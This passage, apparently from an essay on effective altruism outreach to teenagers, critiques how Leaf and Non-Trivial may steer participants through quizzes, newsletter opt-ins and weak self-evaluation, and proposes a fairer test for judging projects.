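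The course had no known prizes, but its compulsory quizzes included questions, such as whether a charity was doing good, that a learner can pass by working out what the author thinks. Teachers who use EA material with teenagers can avoid this by marking the reasoning instead of the conclusion, and by assigning a strong critique alongside the argument, not in a separate session at the end.

Applicants can feel pressure even when prize criteria are neutral. On their application forms, Leaf and Non-Trivial ask whether applicants would like newsletters from other organizations. In 2026 this brought more than 15,000 subscriptions to six of those organizations, including 80,000 Hours. Applicants may have ticked the box out of interest or because they thought it would help them get in.

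Non-Trivial's checks on its progress are also limited. Its main measure for 2025 was how strongly participants agreed with the statement "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research". In 2026 it added that no participant in the Research Foundations Program had reported harm connected with ideology. Both are useful, but a student who has absorbed a view without examining it will usually feel that she chose it freely, and she won't report it as harm. A harder test would be to give the judges well-argued projects that reject EA's priorities and see whether the judges score them as highly as equally good projects that accept those priorities.
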